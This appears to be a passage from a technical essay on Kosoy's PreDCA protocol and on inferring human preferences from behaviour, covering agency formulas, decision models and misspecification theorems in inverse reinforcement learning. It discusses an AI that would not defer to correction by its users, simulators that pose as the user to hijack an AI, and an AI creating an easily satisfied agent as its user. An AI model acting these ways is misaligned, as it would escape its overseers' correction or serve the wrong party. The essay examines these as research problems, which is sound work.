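If the actual computational universe is 10, the lamp is lit. It would also be lit in 11, but not in 00 or 01, so the lit lamp leaves 10 and 11 as possibilities. P outputs 1 in both, while Q's output differs between them, so this world runs P but not Q. In general, the transform assigns a set α to each computational universe γ and physical state φ. This set contains the computational universes that are physically indistinguishable from γ. A program runs if its output is the same throughout α.

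If the lamp instead lights up when P and Q give different outputs, α is {10, 01}. Neither program has a fixed output in that set, but the lamp still carries information about how their outputs are related. Kosoy and Appel allow for such cases, which they call entanglement between computations.

The program P can also be Ana. As a program, she takes everything she has perceived so far and returns her next action. If the kettle would have stayed cold had she returned a different action on this morning's input, then the universe runs Ana on that input. No one has to specify which atoms make up Ana, and the test is the same whether the physical part of the hypothesis describes cells or fields.

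An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian belief is a single one. The agent judges each course of action by the worst case in the set. The transform needs sets because with single distributions it degenerates, and more or less every program counts as running all the time.

Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA, objected that the transform finds all the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, including some that don't run. Kosoy agrees with this description. For example, one program might search for a proof that a formal theory is consistent, and another for a contradiction in it. At most one can succeed, so their outputs are linked. Even if a computer runs only the first, the physical world would have to be different for the second to have a different output, so the transform finds the second program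 too.

In a more worrying version from Soto, a program simulates a room in which a person gets an electric shock if a computer finds the contradiction, and the program outputs whether the person screamed. A universe that runs only the search for a consistency proof has information about that output, so Soto asked whether it contains the person. Kosoy replied that it doesn't, because a real person involves many more computations than the final scream, including everything the person does before it, and the transform would show that those computations were missing. This seems a good answer for something as complicated as a person, but the ambiguity remains for small programs.

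Treating people as programs also changes the problem of copies. Kosoy holds that any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human. An accurate enough model of Ana inside the AI's computers would therefore be the same program as Ana. The earlier tests could not tell the two apart, but here E would return the same preferences from either.

What counts as a person's inputs and outputs is less settled. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions or electrical potentials at the edge of the brain, and whether an inner monologue counts as input and output. She plans to use a measure of agency to identify which running programs are agents, with their inputs and outputs already defined. She suspects that a later version of the theory would class some of our inner mental life as input and output, but says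 she doesn't know how the method would work out for humans.

### From precursors to the user

PreDCA starts by narrowing down the agents. An agent H is a *precursor* of the AI, G, if there is some policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) such that G's code would never have run if H had followed it. Ana is a precursor because she could have left the machine switched off. Her cat is probably one too, since it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth before the machine existed.

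The condition excludes agents that exist only because of what G does. Without it, the AI could create an agent with easily satisfied wishes and make that agent its official user.

The definition has a technical difficulty when a hypothesis states with certainty that Ana switches the AI on. Such a hypothesis doesn't specify what would happen if she didn't, so the counterfactual is undefined. Kosoy proposes also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ana's choice open, provided that they aren't much more complex to describe.

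In the original version, the AI then sorts the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. To do this, it can use their measured agency, the computing power available to them, what people know about other AI systems and a rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience. If a hypothesis contains a malign precursor, such as Mu, the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

Several humans will still be left, and Kosoy suggested choosing among them by how closely they interact with the AI. This can be measured by how much information another agent's observations would contain about a random action by G, and how soon. If Ana is sitting at the terminal, she sees every character the AI outputs almost at once, and a camera lets the AI see her response. Her neighbour may hear about the output next week. Ana and the AI form a short causal loop that includes nobody else, as long as the programmers have kept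 other agents out of the room. Kosoy compares the risk of letting another agent in to the horror film *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter with him.

The AI then infers Ana's utility function and acts on it. If it is unsure which hypothesis is true, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the hypotheses, using the utility function of the user identified in each one. It infers Ana's utility function from Ana as she was before it began to influence her, which is meant to remove any reason to change her. Because the AI has identified Ana as a program, it has more than a record of what she did. The program also determines what she would have done in situations she never faced, which a learner that only watches her has to guess.

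All of this specifies what the AI should optimise, but not how to compute it. Computing it exactly would mean going through every hypothesis and every program, which nobody could do. Kosoy hopes that some practical algorithm will approximate the result, much as practical learning methods approximate ideal ones without tracking every possibility.

### The formula for a utility function

Suppose the AI has found the program that is Ana and wants to know whether she is maximising some utility function U. Let s(U) be the share of random policies that would do at least as well by U, in her position, as her actual policy does. Her agency with respect to U is

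g(U) = −log₂ s(U).

The quantity g measures how unlikely a random policy is to do as well as Ana. It is 1 if half of all random policies do as well as she does, and 10 if one in 1,024 does.

A function that rewards doing exactly what Ana does would get the highest agency, as it did with MacDermott and colleagues' score, so Kosoy penalises complexity. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The probability that U is Ana's utility function is proportional to the weight

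w(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / s(U).

Taking logarithms gives log₂ w(U) = g(U) − K(U). A utility function's weight doubles for every bit of luck it would take to score as well as Ana on that function, and halves for every bit it takes to write the function down.

Suppose we watch Ana walk to work on twelve mornings, each time by the left or the right route. On ten of them only one route gets her there early, and on the other two both do. She arrives early every time. A random policy that tosses a coin each morning would arrive early on all twelve with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the goal "arrive early" takes 4 bits to write down, its weight is 1,024/2⁴ = 64.

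A rival function rewards exactly the twelve routes that Ana took. Only one coin-toss policy in 4,096 scores as well as she does on this function, so her agency is higher, at 12 bits. But writing down the list of routes also takes 12 bits, so the function's weight is 4,096/4,096 = 1. If these are the only candidates, "arrive early" has a probability of 64/65, or about 98 per cent.

| Utility function | Assumed length | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
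|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive early | 4 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 64 |
| Take exactly Ana's routes | 12 bits | 1 in 4,096 | 1 |
| All outcomes are equally good | 1 bit | All | 1/2 |
| Arrive late | 5 bits | All | 1/32 |

The third row is the all-zero function that caused problems for inverse reinforcement learning. Here every random policy does as well by it as Ana does, so it gets no credit for fitting her record. The fourth row matters because someone who seeks early arrival and someone who avoids it get very different weights here, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' score was the same for both.

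Coin-toss policies cause trouble when the record is long. Suppose a program that reproduces all of Ana's decisions takes a million bits. After two million yes-or-no decisions, the function "do what this program does" has a weight of about 2 to the power of 1,000,000. Unless Ana pursues her real goals almost perfectly, this function will outweigh them, and the AI will conclude that she only wants to behave like herself.

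The remedy is to draw the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones, as one variant in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does. A random policy is then a copy of Ana with probability roughly 2^(−1,000,000). The share s(U) can't fall below this probability, so the weight of the copying function stays near 1 however long the record gets.

But the same ceiling applies to sensible goals. If "take the faster route" is itself a 6-bit policy, s can't fall much below 1/64, and the weight of "arrive early" can't rise much above 4. A goal stands out only if a policy that achieves it is much harder to describe than the goal itself, as with winning at chess. This condition excludes a thermostat's goal, which helps distinguish Ana from her heating system, but it may also exclude many of Ana's small everyday aims.

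### Simulators that pose as the user

Soto doubted that classification could keep out attackers like Mu. A model of human cognition would have to be extremely precise to exclude them, because a simulator can be as similar to a human as the AI's search through hypotheses allows. He worried more broadly that PreDCA only moves the danger elsewhere. The AI has to search a huge space of hypotheses for the true one, and its actions depend on what it finds, so the programmers still have to filter dangerous things out of a huge space with approximate methods.

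Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the model of human cognition or the elaborate filtering was necessary. She now relied on the causal loop. An agent counts as a user if its causal loop with the AI is tight enough, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user.

Soto then asked whether a simulator could get around the loop between Ana and the AI. It might change microscopic details of the simulation in response to its own behaviour, or slow the simulation down so that it receives the AI's outputs before the simulated Ana does. Kosoy answered that the AI will reject a simulation that doesn't match everything the AI can observe. The simulation therefore has to compute Ana and the AI responding to each other, and the simulator can't loosen that loop. Soto pointed out that this is only strictly true if the AI knows every detail of its surroundings. If it doesn't,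 a simulator could delay the signals slightly. Kosoy said that Ana would still be within the threshold, so the hypothesis would contain two users and be discarded.

Kosoy was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a rough version of Ana, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to qualify as an agent. That would leave the simulator as the only user. She suggested that the theory might need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent" that could count as a user. She also thought it possible that anything close enough to Ana to fool the AI would turn out to be an agent with similar goals, which would remove the problem. Neither suggestion has a proof.

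The main hope for this part of the protocol is Kosoy's conjecture, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will come to similar conclusions. Agents of the usual kind may not, because each treats its own viewpoint as special and so takes seriously the simulators who would want to simulate it in particular. Physicalist agents have no special viewpoint, so if someone simulates the AI's surroundings in detail, including Ana, she and the AI should consider themselves equally likely to be in the simulation. The AI would then believe only things that Ana could also come to believe.

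Soto had pointed to the variety of possible attacks. Kosoy answered that cryptographers also face a vast range of attacks and still have protocols that are secure against all of them, given certain assumptions. The comparison shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle. But cryptographers have proofs that reduce security to a few well-studied assumptions, while the agreement conjecture is still informal and applies to Ana only if she is a physicalist agent herself, which Kosoy leaves open.

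### People who make mistakes

The route example was easy because Ana never made a mistake. If she had arrived early on only eight of the ten mornings that mattered, 56 of the 1,024 coin-toss sequences would have done at least as well. The weight of "arrive early" would then fall from 64 to about 1.14, barely above the weight of the list of her exact routes.

More data helps if her mistakes are random. If she arrives early on 80 of 100 working days on which the route matters, only about one coin-toss policy in 1.8 billion does as well, and the weight of "arrive early" rises to about 110 million. But suppose all 20 late arrivals were on Mondays, when she is tired and takes the scenic route out of habit. The function "arrive early, but late on Mondays" fits all 100 days. If it takes 10 bits to write down, its weight is 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. The formula then treats her Monday habit as something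 she wants, and observing more Mondays like these strengthens that conclusion.

Soto similarly argued that people have so many systematic biases that even a very capable theory might fail to separate their values from the quirks of their civilisation, and that getting those values wrong could have awful consequences. He also thought that acting on the values of people alive today would permanently shape the future, even if those people wanted to leave moral questions open for later generations. Kosoy didn't think this kind of lock-in was a meaningful concern. In her view, Ana's utility function already includes whatever Ana wants for future generations, and there is no further standard that the AI should serve instead.

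Kosoy holds that PreDCA doesn't require perfect users. She suspects that an imperfect agent's finite g makes its utility function somewhat ambiguous, but that the AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she adds that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and usually change it when we learn about it. She therefore attributes such behaviour to noise, limited information or limited computing power, and not to our preferences.

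This could help with the Mondays, because Ana's program also determines what she would do if someone showed her the pattern. If she would set an earlier alarm, that counts against the Monday function. It wouldn't help with biases that people defend when someone points them out.

Kosoy also rejects the general objection that humans have no utility function. She compares a human's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it isn't perfectly well defined, since it is unclear which particles belong to the sun. She also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is "aligned" already assumes that people have values for it to be aligned with. That is a fair reason to use the model, but it doesn't show that the formula will find the values people have in mind. The Monday example suggests that it could find something more precise that people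 would like less.

The method also has a problem, which Kosoy herself points out. The AI can infer a utility function more or less perfectly only from someone who already pursues it perfectly, and such a person has no use for an assistant. With anyone else, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. She proposes giving the AI some advantage that doesn't depend on inferring the goal better, preferably faster computers.

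Even for a perfect agent, the inferred utility function may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She later added a note that the conjecture as stated is false, though other versions might be true.

### Preferences that the theory could not express

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a utility function assigns value to the computations the universe runs, not to physical states. It can therefore depend on whether the universe runs the computation that is Ana's friend, safe and well, without mentioning atoms or fields. This means it doesn't have to be translated when the AI's theory of physics changes.

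In return, the original theory put a strange limit on preferences, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. An agent could value the running of a computation but couldn't object to it. Suppose Ana thinks it would be terrible to run a detailed simulation of a person in agony. The theory couldn't represent this. The best available translation of her utility function would leave the simulation out, so the AI would be indifferent to it. Kosoy thought this might not matter much in practice, because the AI would have no strong reason to run such a simulation. That isn't very reassuring, since an indifferent AI would run it whenever it was useful for something else.

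The theory also doesn't define how many times a universe runs a computation, so if two people had exactly the same experience, that experience would count only once. Kosoy has philosophical arguments for this, but Soto replied that Ana may disagree, and that the AI is supposed to act on her view.

Kosoy considered monotonicity by far the theory's biggest problem. For some time, every solution she knew required accepting an odd philosophical claim. She later reported a solution that seemed satisfactory, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the theory without the monotonicity restriction.

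### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) simplifies PreDCA for an AI closer to existing ones. It assumes the AI learns a world model and plans by searching it, like the game-playing program EfficientZero. It proposes using a mathematical definition of agency to find the human in that model, infer the human's goals and direct the search towards them, without most of the infra-Bayesian theory. This makes the idea much easier to picture in a real system. But without something like the bridge transform, the programmers again have to work out which of a network's unlabelled variables are the human's observations and actions.

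Kosoy kept the theory but changed the protocol, which by 2023 she called "physicalist superimitation". An ordinary imitator tries to behave like the person it copies, while a superimitator pursues that person's goals more effectively. The new version dropped the classifier for malign precursors, leaving the causal loop to pick out the user. An optional step infers the user's beliefs as well as their utility function, and has the possible users from different hypotheses bargain over what the AI should do.

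Kosoy originally listed as a weakness that PreDCA wouldn't defer to its users. Once the AI was confident that it had identified them correctly, it would accept correction only as far as their inferred utility function called for it. The 2023 version keeps this feature. Kosoy considers openness to correction an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise, and is pessimistic about methods built on it. Because the AI wouldn't defer to Ana, an error in identifying her or inferring her goals would be hard to correct, which makes the unproved parts of the protocol more serious than they would be in a system she could overrule.

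In 2023 she described the protocol as an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not yet rigorous. The next stages would be a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic model, and finally an implementation. She prioritized the underlying theory of agents over all of these.

The protocol has been renamed again, to "computational superimitation" (COSI), and the theory is now "formal computational realism". Kosoy has said that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI on COSI or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models. She added that she would stop waiting for stronger validation if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would also bind her own project.

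Publications since 2023 are mostly about foundations. Kosoy's recent posts cover topics such as online learning with ambiguous predictions and guarantees for decisions under imprecise beliefs, and none is a new account of the protocol. As of 2026, nobody has published a rigorous version of COSI or run its agent detector on a world model that contains a person.

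## Choosing a model of how the operator decides

Even after the system has found Ana in its world model M and identified which events are her choices, the extraction rule E needs a *decision model* to infer her preferences from those choices. A decision model is an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs produce what she does. M can predict Ana without one, but the decision model determines whether E treats a habit, such as her late Mondays, as a preference or a mistake.

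### The Boltzmann model

The simplest decision model says that Ana always picks the best option. A single slip is enough to contradict it, because it gives every mistake a probability of zero. Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore uses a softer assumption, that she is *Boltzmann-rational*. This is the Boltzmann rule from MacDermott and colleagues' score, applied to sequences of decisions. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The probability that she takes a is then

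P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b open to her, and β again sets how reliably she picks the better ones. If tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 1, she takes tea 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3.

Solving for the values gives the learner its rule for working backwards:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) · ln( P(a | s) / P(b | s) ).

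Differences in value therefore show up as ratios of frequencies, which makes Ana's mistakes useful. If she never took coffee, the learner would know that she prefers tea, but not by how much. Training AI assistants on human ratings relies on a similar assumption. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse writes that the method assumes that the raters' labels reflect the underlying reward function apart from Boltzmann noise.

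A related model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that Ana maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping her choices random. Choosing a street with three equally good cafés is then worth up to α·ln 3, or about 1.1α, more to her than choosing a street with one. She might often go to the first street even if the single café were slightly better.

### Six now or ten later

All of these models treat Ana's mistakes as noise around good decisions, so a consistent bias causes trouble. Suppose she can have a reward worth 6 now or one worth 10 later. She halves whatever is delayed, so she compares 6 with 5. With β = 1, she takes the later reward with probability

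e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁶) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

If she didn't halve the later reward, she would take it 98 per cent of the time. A learner that is given β and the value of the immediate reward, but models her as unbiased, calculates ln(0.27/0.73) = −1. It therefore estimates that the later reward is worth 1 less than the immediate one, or 5 instead of 10.

Collecting more data doesn't help. After 1,000 such choices the learner's estimate will be about 5, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so it will be very confident in a number that is off by half. It also predicts her next choice perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the mistake.

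The error harms Ana once the system starts choosing for her, because it will always take the 6. When she chooses for herself, she waits 27 per cent of the time and gets 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 6, or about 7.1 on average. The system does worse because it removes the noise from her choices but keeps her bias.

This assumes that the halving is a mistake. Someone who cared only half as much about later rewards would make the same choices, and the assistant would be right about her.

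### False beliefs and temptation

The obvious remedy is to include the bias in the decision model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a roughly optimal choice might predict the smoking well but misidentify what the person values.

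Their model of inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting. A reward U at a delay of d counts as

U / (1 + k·d),

where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and a delay of 1, this gives Ana's halving. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes her mind and takes the $100.

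Her plan depends on whether she foresees this change of mind. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts the change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small map on which a person is walking to lunch and the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop.

For example, suppose the doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the café is five, and k = 1. A doughnut is worth 6 when eaten. The café meal is worth 2 when eaten and another 10 one step later. At the start, the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal as 2/6 + 10/7 ≈ 1.8, so the naive planner sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as 2/3 + 10/4 ≈ 3.2, so she goes in. A sophisticated planner would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

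To work backwards from such walks, the learner considers many possible people, each with a utility function, a set of beliefs about which places are open, a discount strength k, a noise level, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible person is proportional to their prior probability times the probability that they would take the observed walk. If a person heads for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop, the learner infers that she is either very erratic or a naive planner who prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

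A person's beliefs can also help explain her choices. Suppose someone takes the long way to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the second case, the learner should infer that she likes noodles, even though she ended up somewhere else. The example of Ana's friend in hiding requires the same kind of inference, which separates what a person wants from what she thinks is true.

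Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that a walker preferred the café, then saw the walk that ended in the doughnut shop or the one that avoided it. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 31 people explained one walk and 40 explained the other in their own words, without knowing the walker's tastes or what the walker knew. They cited mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most plausible explanations for each walk matched theirs.

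The third experiment is closest to Ana's problem. Fifty people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and had to say which the walker preferred. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges chose it. A model without time inconsistency favours the doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so we can't rule out that the judges were evenly split. But the result does show that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

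The judges were also guessing, so their agreement with the model shows that its inferences about simple everyday situations resemble people's, but not that either is right about a real walker. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### A person who is still learning

Ana may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who tries options and experiences their rewards, while a predictor has to infer the rewards from her choices alone. The paper examines what the predictor can guarantee under two assumptions about how she learns.

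The first assumption is that she has *no regret* in the long run. Her regret after T choices is the total reward that the best single option would have given her, minus what she actually got:

max over a of Σ R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T),

where R is the true reward function, aₜ is her choice at time t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T. Her average loss per choice therefore shrinks towards zero.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a very simple predictor is enough to find good options for such a person. It always predicts that she most prefers the option she chose last. The total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 + f(T), barely more than her own. When her choices also depend on the situation, the predictor stores her last choice in each situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

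Learning the rest of her preferences is impossible in general. Suppose Ana goes to the same café every day. As in the earlier example, she may like only that one or like all four equally, and she has no regret either way. The record is the same in both cases, so any prediction will be far from at least one of the two reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every prediction method there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. If the café closes, the system may have no basis for choosing where to send her.

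Under the second assumption, Ana chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than T. Now her occasional visits to other cafés reveal how she ranks them. The predictor counts the visits and takes logarithms:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) · ( ln pₜ(a) − the average of ln pₜ over all options ),

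where pₜ(a) is the share of her choices so far that went to a. The average sets the zero point, which her choices can't determine. If she has gone to three cafés 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time and β = 1, the values are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

If the total error in Ana's estimates grows like the square root of T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option, and it gets weaker the more rarely she picks the option she chooses least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture related guarantees for how closely the predictor can match her choice probabilities, but haven't proved them.

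They also point out that the Boltzmann assumption doesn't capture human limits well, since this learner eventually estimates every reward perfectly. Ana doesn't halve delayed rewards out of ignorance, so she would keep halving the 10 however often she waited for it. The counting method would then settle on a difference of −1, as the learner did above.

A predictor can sometimes learn more from a person who is still learning than from one who already knows what to do. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons that each dispense an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so a predictor can't infer her tastes from her choices. A beginner doesn't know this, so whether she switches buttons after seeing what she gets is evidence of her preference. If she gets an apple and presses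 the same button again, she probably likes apples.

The predictor has to know that she is learning, though. Giles and Chan ran a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 per cent. When the predictor wrongly treated a learning person as someone with fixed habits, it gave the true function a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning process wrong was much less harmful. One parameter sets how the simulated person gives credit to her earlier actions. When its true value was 0.5, the predictor gave the true function a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Giles and Chan ran no tests on real people.

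### Which errors leave the answer intact

Each richer model removes one source of error but leaves others. Skalse argues in his agenda that we won't eliminate them all, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to a solution to artificial general intelligence. So he asks whether a mostly accurate decision model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. If it isn't, he thinks we should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning.

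Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the question up in a way that covers any decision model. Write f for the model that the learner assumes and g for the process that really produces Ana's behaviour. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy, with a probability for each action. If her true reward function is R*, the learner sees g(R*) and ends up with some R′ for which

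f(R′) = g(R*).

In the example, g halves delayed rewards and f doesn't, so a delayed reward of 5 under f produces the same behaviour as a delayed reward of 10 under g. The mismatch between f and g is the *misspecification*.

The model f is robust to g if every R′ the learner could infer is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate also require that the learner would infer an equivalent R′ if f were correct, and that Ana never does anything f rules out. They use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

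| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the best actions are the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The Boltzmann model does best when judged by the weaker standard. Suppose Ana took 30 per cent off delayed rewards instead of half. She would compare 6 with 7 and wait 73 per cent of the time. The learner would wrongly value the later reward at 7, but would still choose correctly between these two options. With the original halving, Ana is no longer more likely to choose the better option, so the guarantee fails.

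The guarantee, even when it holds, covers only the environment in which the learner watched Ana. If someone offers her a new choice between 8 now and the same 10 later, a system that values the later reward at 7 will take the 8. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies after the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the model describes her perfectly.

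A wrong β does little harm because it scales all the inferred differences in value by the same factor. If an unbiased Ana with β = 1 waits 98 per cent of the time and the learner assumes β = 2, it infers a difference of 2 instead of 4 and still ranks waiting higher.

A wrong discount factor γ is more serious. (This is the β of an earlier section; here β is the reliability of her choices.) For all three models, any error in γ removes the guarantee, and so does any error in the probabilities of her actions' outcomes. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because researchers often pick γ arbitrarily. They supposed that a nearly correct γ would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work.

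### How far small errors spread

Later work contradicted them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standard with a distance d between reward functions. Subtracting one function from the other would be a misleading measure, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the preferences the same, while a tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but represent opposite preferences.

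Their distance first removes everything that has no effect on the ranking of policies, including overall scale, and then compares what is left. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 the reverse ranking. At 0.5 the two functions are roughly unrelated, as almost all pairs are. They call f ε-robust to g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε,

together with the side conditions from before.

They prove exactly when this holds for the Boltzmann and entropy models. Ana must behave as the assumed model would for some other reward function, and that function must always be within ε of her real one. Ana meets the first condition when she halves the later reward, because she acts like an unbiased person who values it at 5. But there are only two options to rank, and lowering the later reward from 10 to 5 reverses their order, so d is 1.

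A decision model is continuous if tiny changes in the rewards cause only tiny changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and entropy models. One theorem shows that no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy is off, however slightly. For example, suppose Ana is almost indifferent between tea, worth 6.01 to her, and coffee, worth 6.00. At β = 1, she takes tea 50.25 per cent of the time. With the values swapped, she would take it 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed policy can reverse her inferred preferences.

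If Ana's preferences really are faint, she loses only 0.01 per cup when we get this backwards. The distance doesn't depend on overall scale, so reversing faint preferences gives as large a distance as reversing strong ones. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee is impossible, but not that typical errors do much harm.

By the theorem about γ, for any two different discount factors, however close, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in a trivial world where actions have no effect. This is because large rewards may cancel at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a loan gives Ana 950 now and costs her 1,000 one step later. If her γ is 0.95, the loan is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, and she is indifferent. A learner that assumes γ = 0.96 and knows the cost of repayment infers that the money is worth 960 to her. At her real discount factor, each loan then appears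 to benefit her by 10, which could outweigh real preferences worth 1 or 2.

A smaller error in γ can do this kind of damage when the amounts that cancel are larger. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so we don't have an exact value for Ana. The same theorem holds for errors about what actions lead to, and the two versions can again be arbitrarily close.

These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate the definition. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that the guarantee might be restored if the programmers know enough about Ana to exclude reward functions with huge cancelling terms without excluding her real one. They also suggest that a probabilistic definition might give more favourable results. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification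 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines these results with related ones, and Skalse says that his doctoral thesis has roughly the same content.

### Ordinary errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove a negative result, but they consider it unlikely to matter in practice. Their learner represents the reward function with parameters θ and picks the values that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the decision model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed choice probabilities match the real ones and grows as the two differ more.

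The bad result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour is within ε of the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. For example, she might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.38 degrees but not by 12.37 or 12.39, which no real driver would be.

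They rule such people out by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least some amount c > 0. They explain this as meaning that once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Under this assumption, and if only one θ fits the person best, they prove that

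average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence,

where θ′ is the inferred value and θ* the true one. Improving the decision model therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

The learner's error grows gradually in this way when Ana chooses between two rewards. If she discounted the later reward by only 5 per cent, the learner would value it at 9.5, and if she discounted it by 10 per cent, at 9. But the guarantee can be very weak. When she discounts it by half, the KL divergence is about 2.36. If the learner allows the later reward any value from 0 to 12, the largest c that works is about 0.0006, and the formula limits the error to about 87. The actual error is 5, and no error in that range could exceed 12.

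Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward function usually fits the data, that the difference between parameters is a poor measure of the difference between preferences, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They treat the first problem as a separate issue, mention better measures as future work, and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. But in their experiments, small errors in the decision model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. The experiments used grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and data from real people.

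The two groups' theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every reward function, and find that small errors can destroy it. Hong and colleagues prove a less general result about average errors. Their kind of result is probably enough for a movie recommender. It is less reassuring for a very capable system that searches hard for the best-rated outcome, because that search may lead to the unusual situations in which the inferred rewards are wrong.

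Serious biases affect learning differently from small errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know what kind of bias a simulated person has with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, one simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward without considering a more distant one. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

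A known bias sometimes helps the learner. Suppose the learner must determine whether Ana's later reward is worth 10 or 12. An unbiased Ana would wait 98.2 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.8 per cent in the second, which are hard to tell apart. With the halving, she waits 27 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. A learner that accounts for the halving can distinguish the two cases after a few dozen choices.

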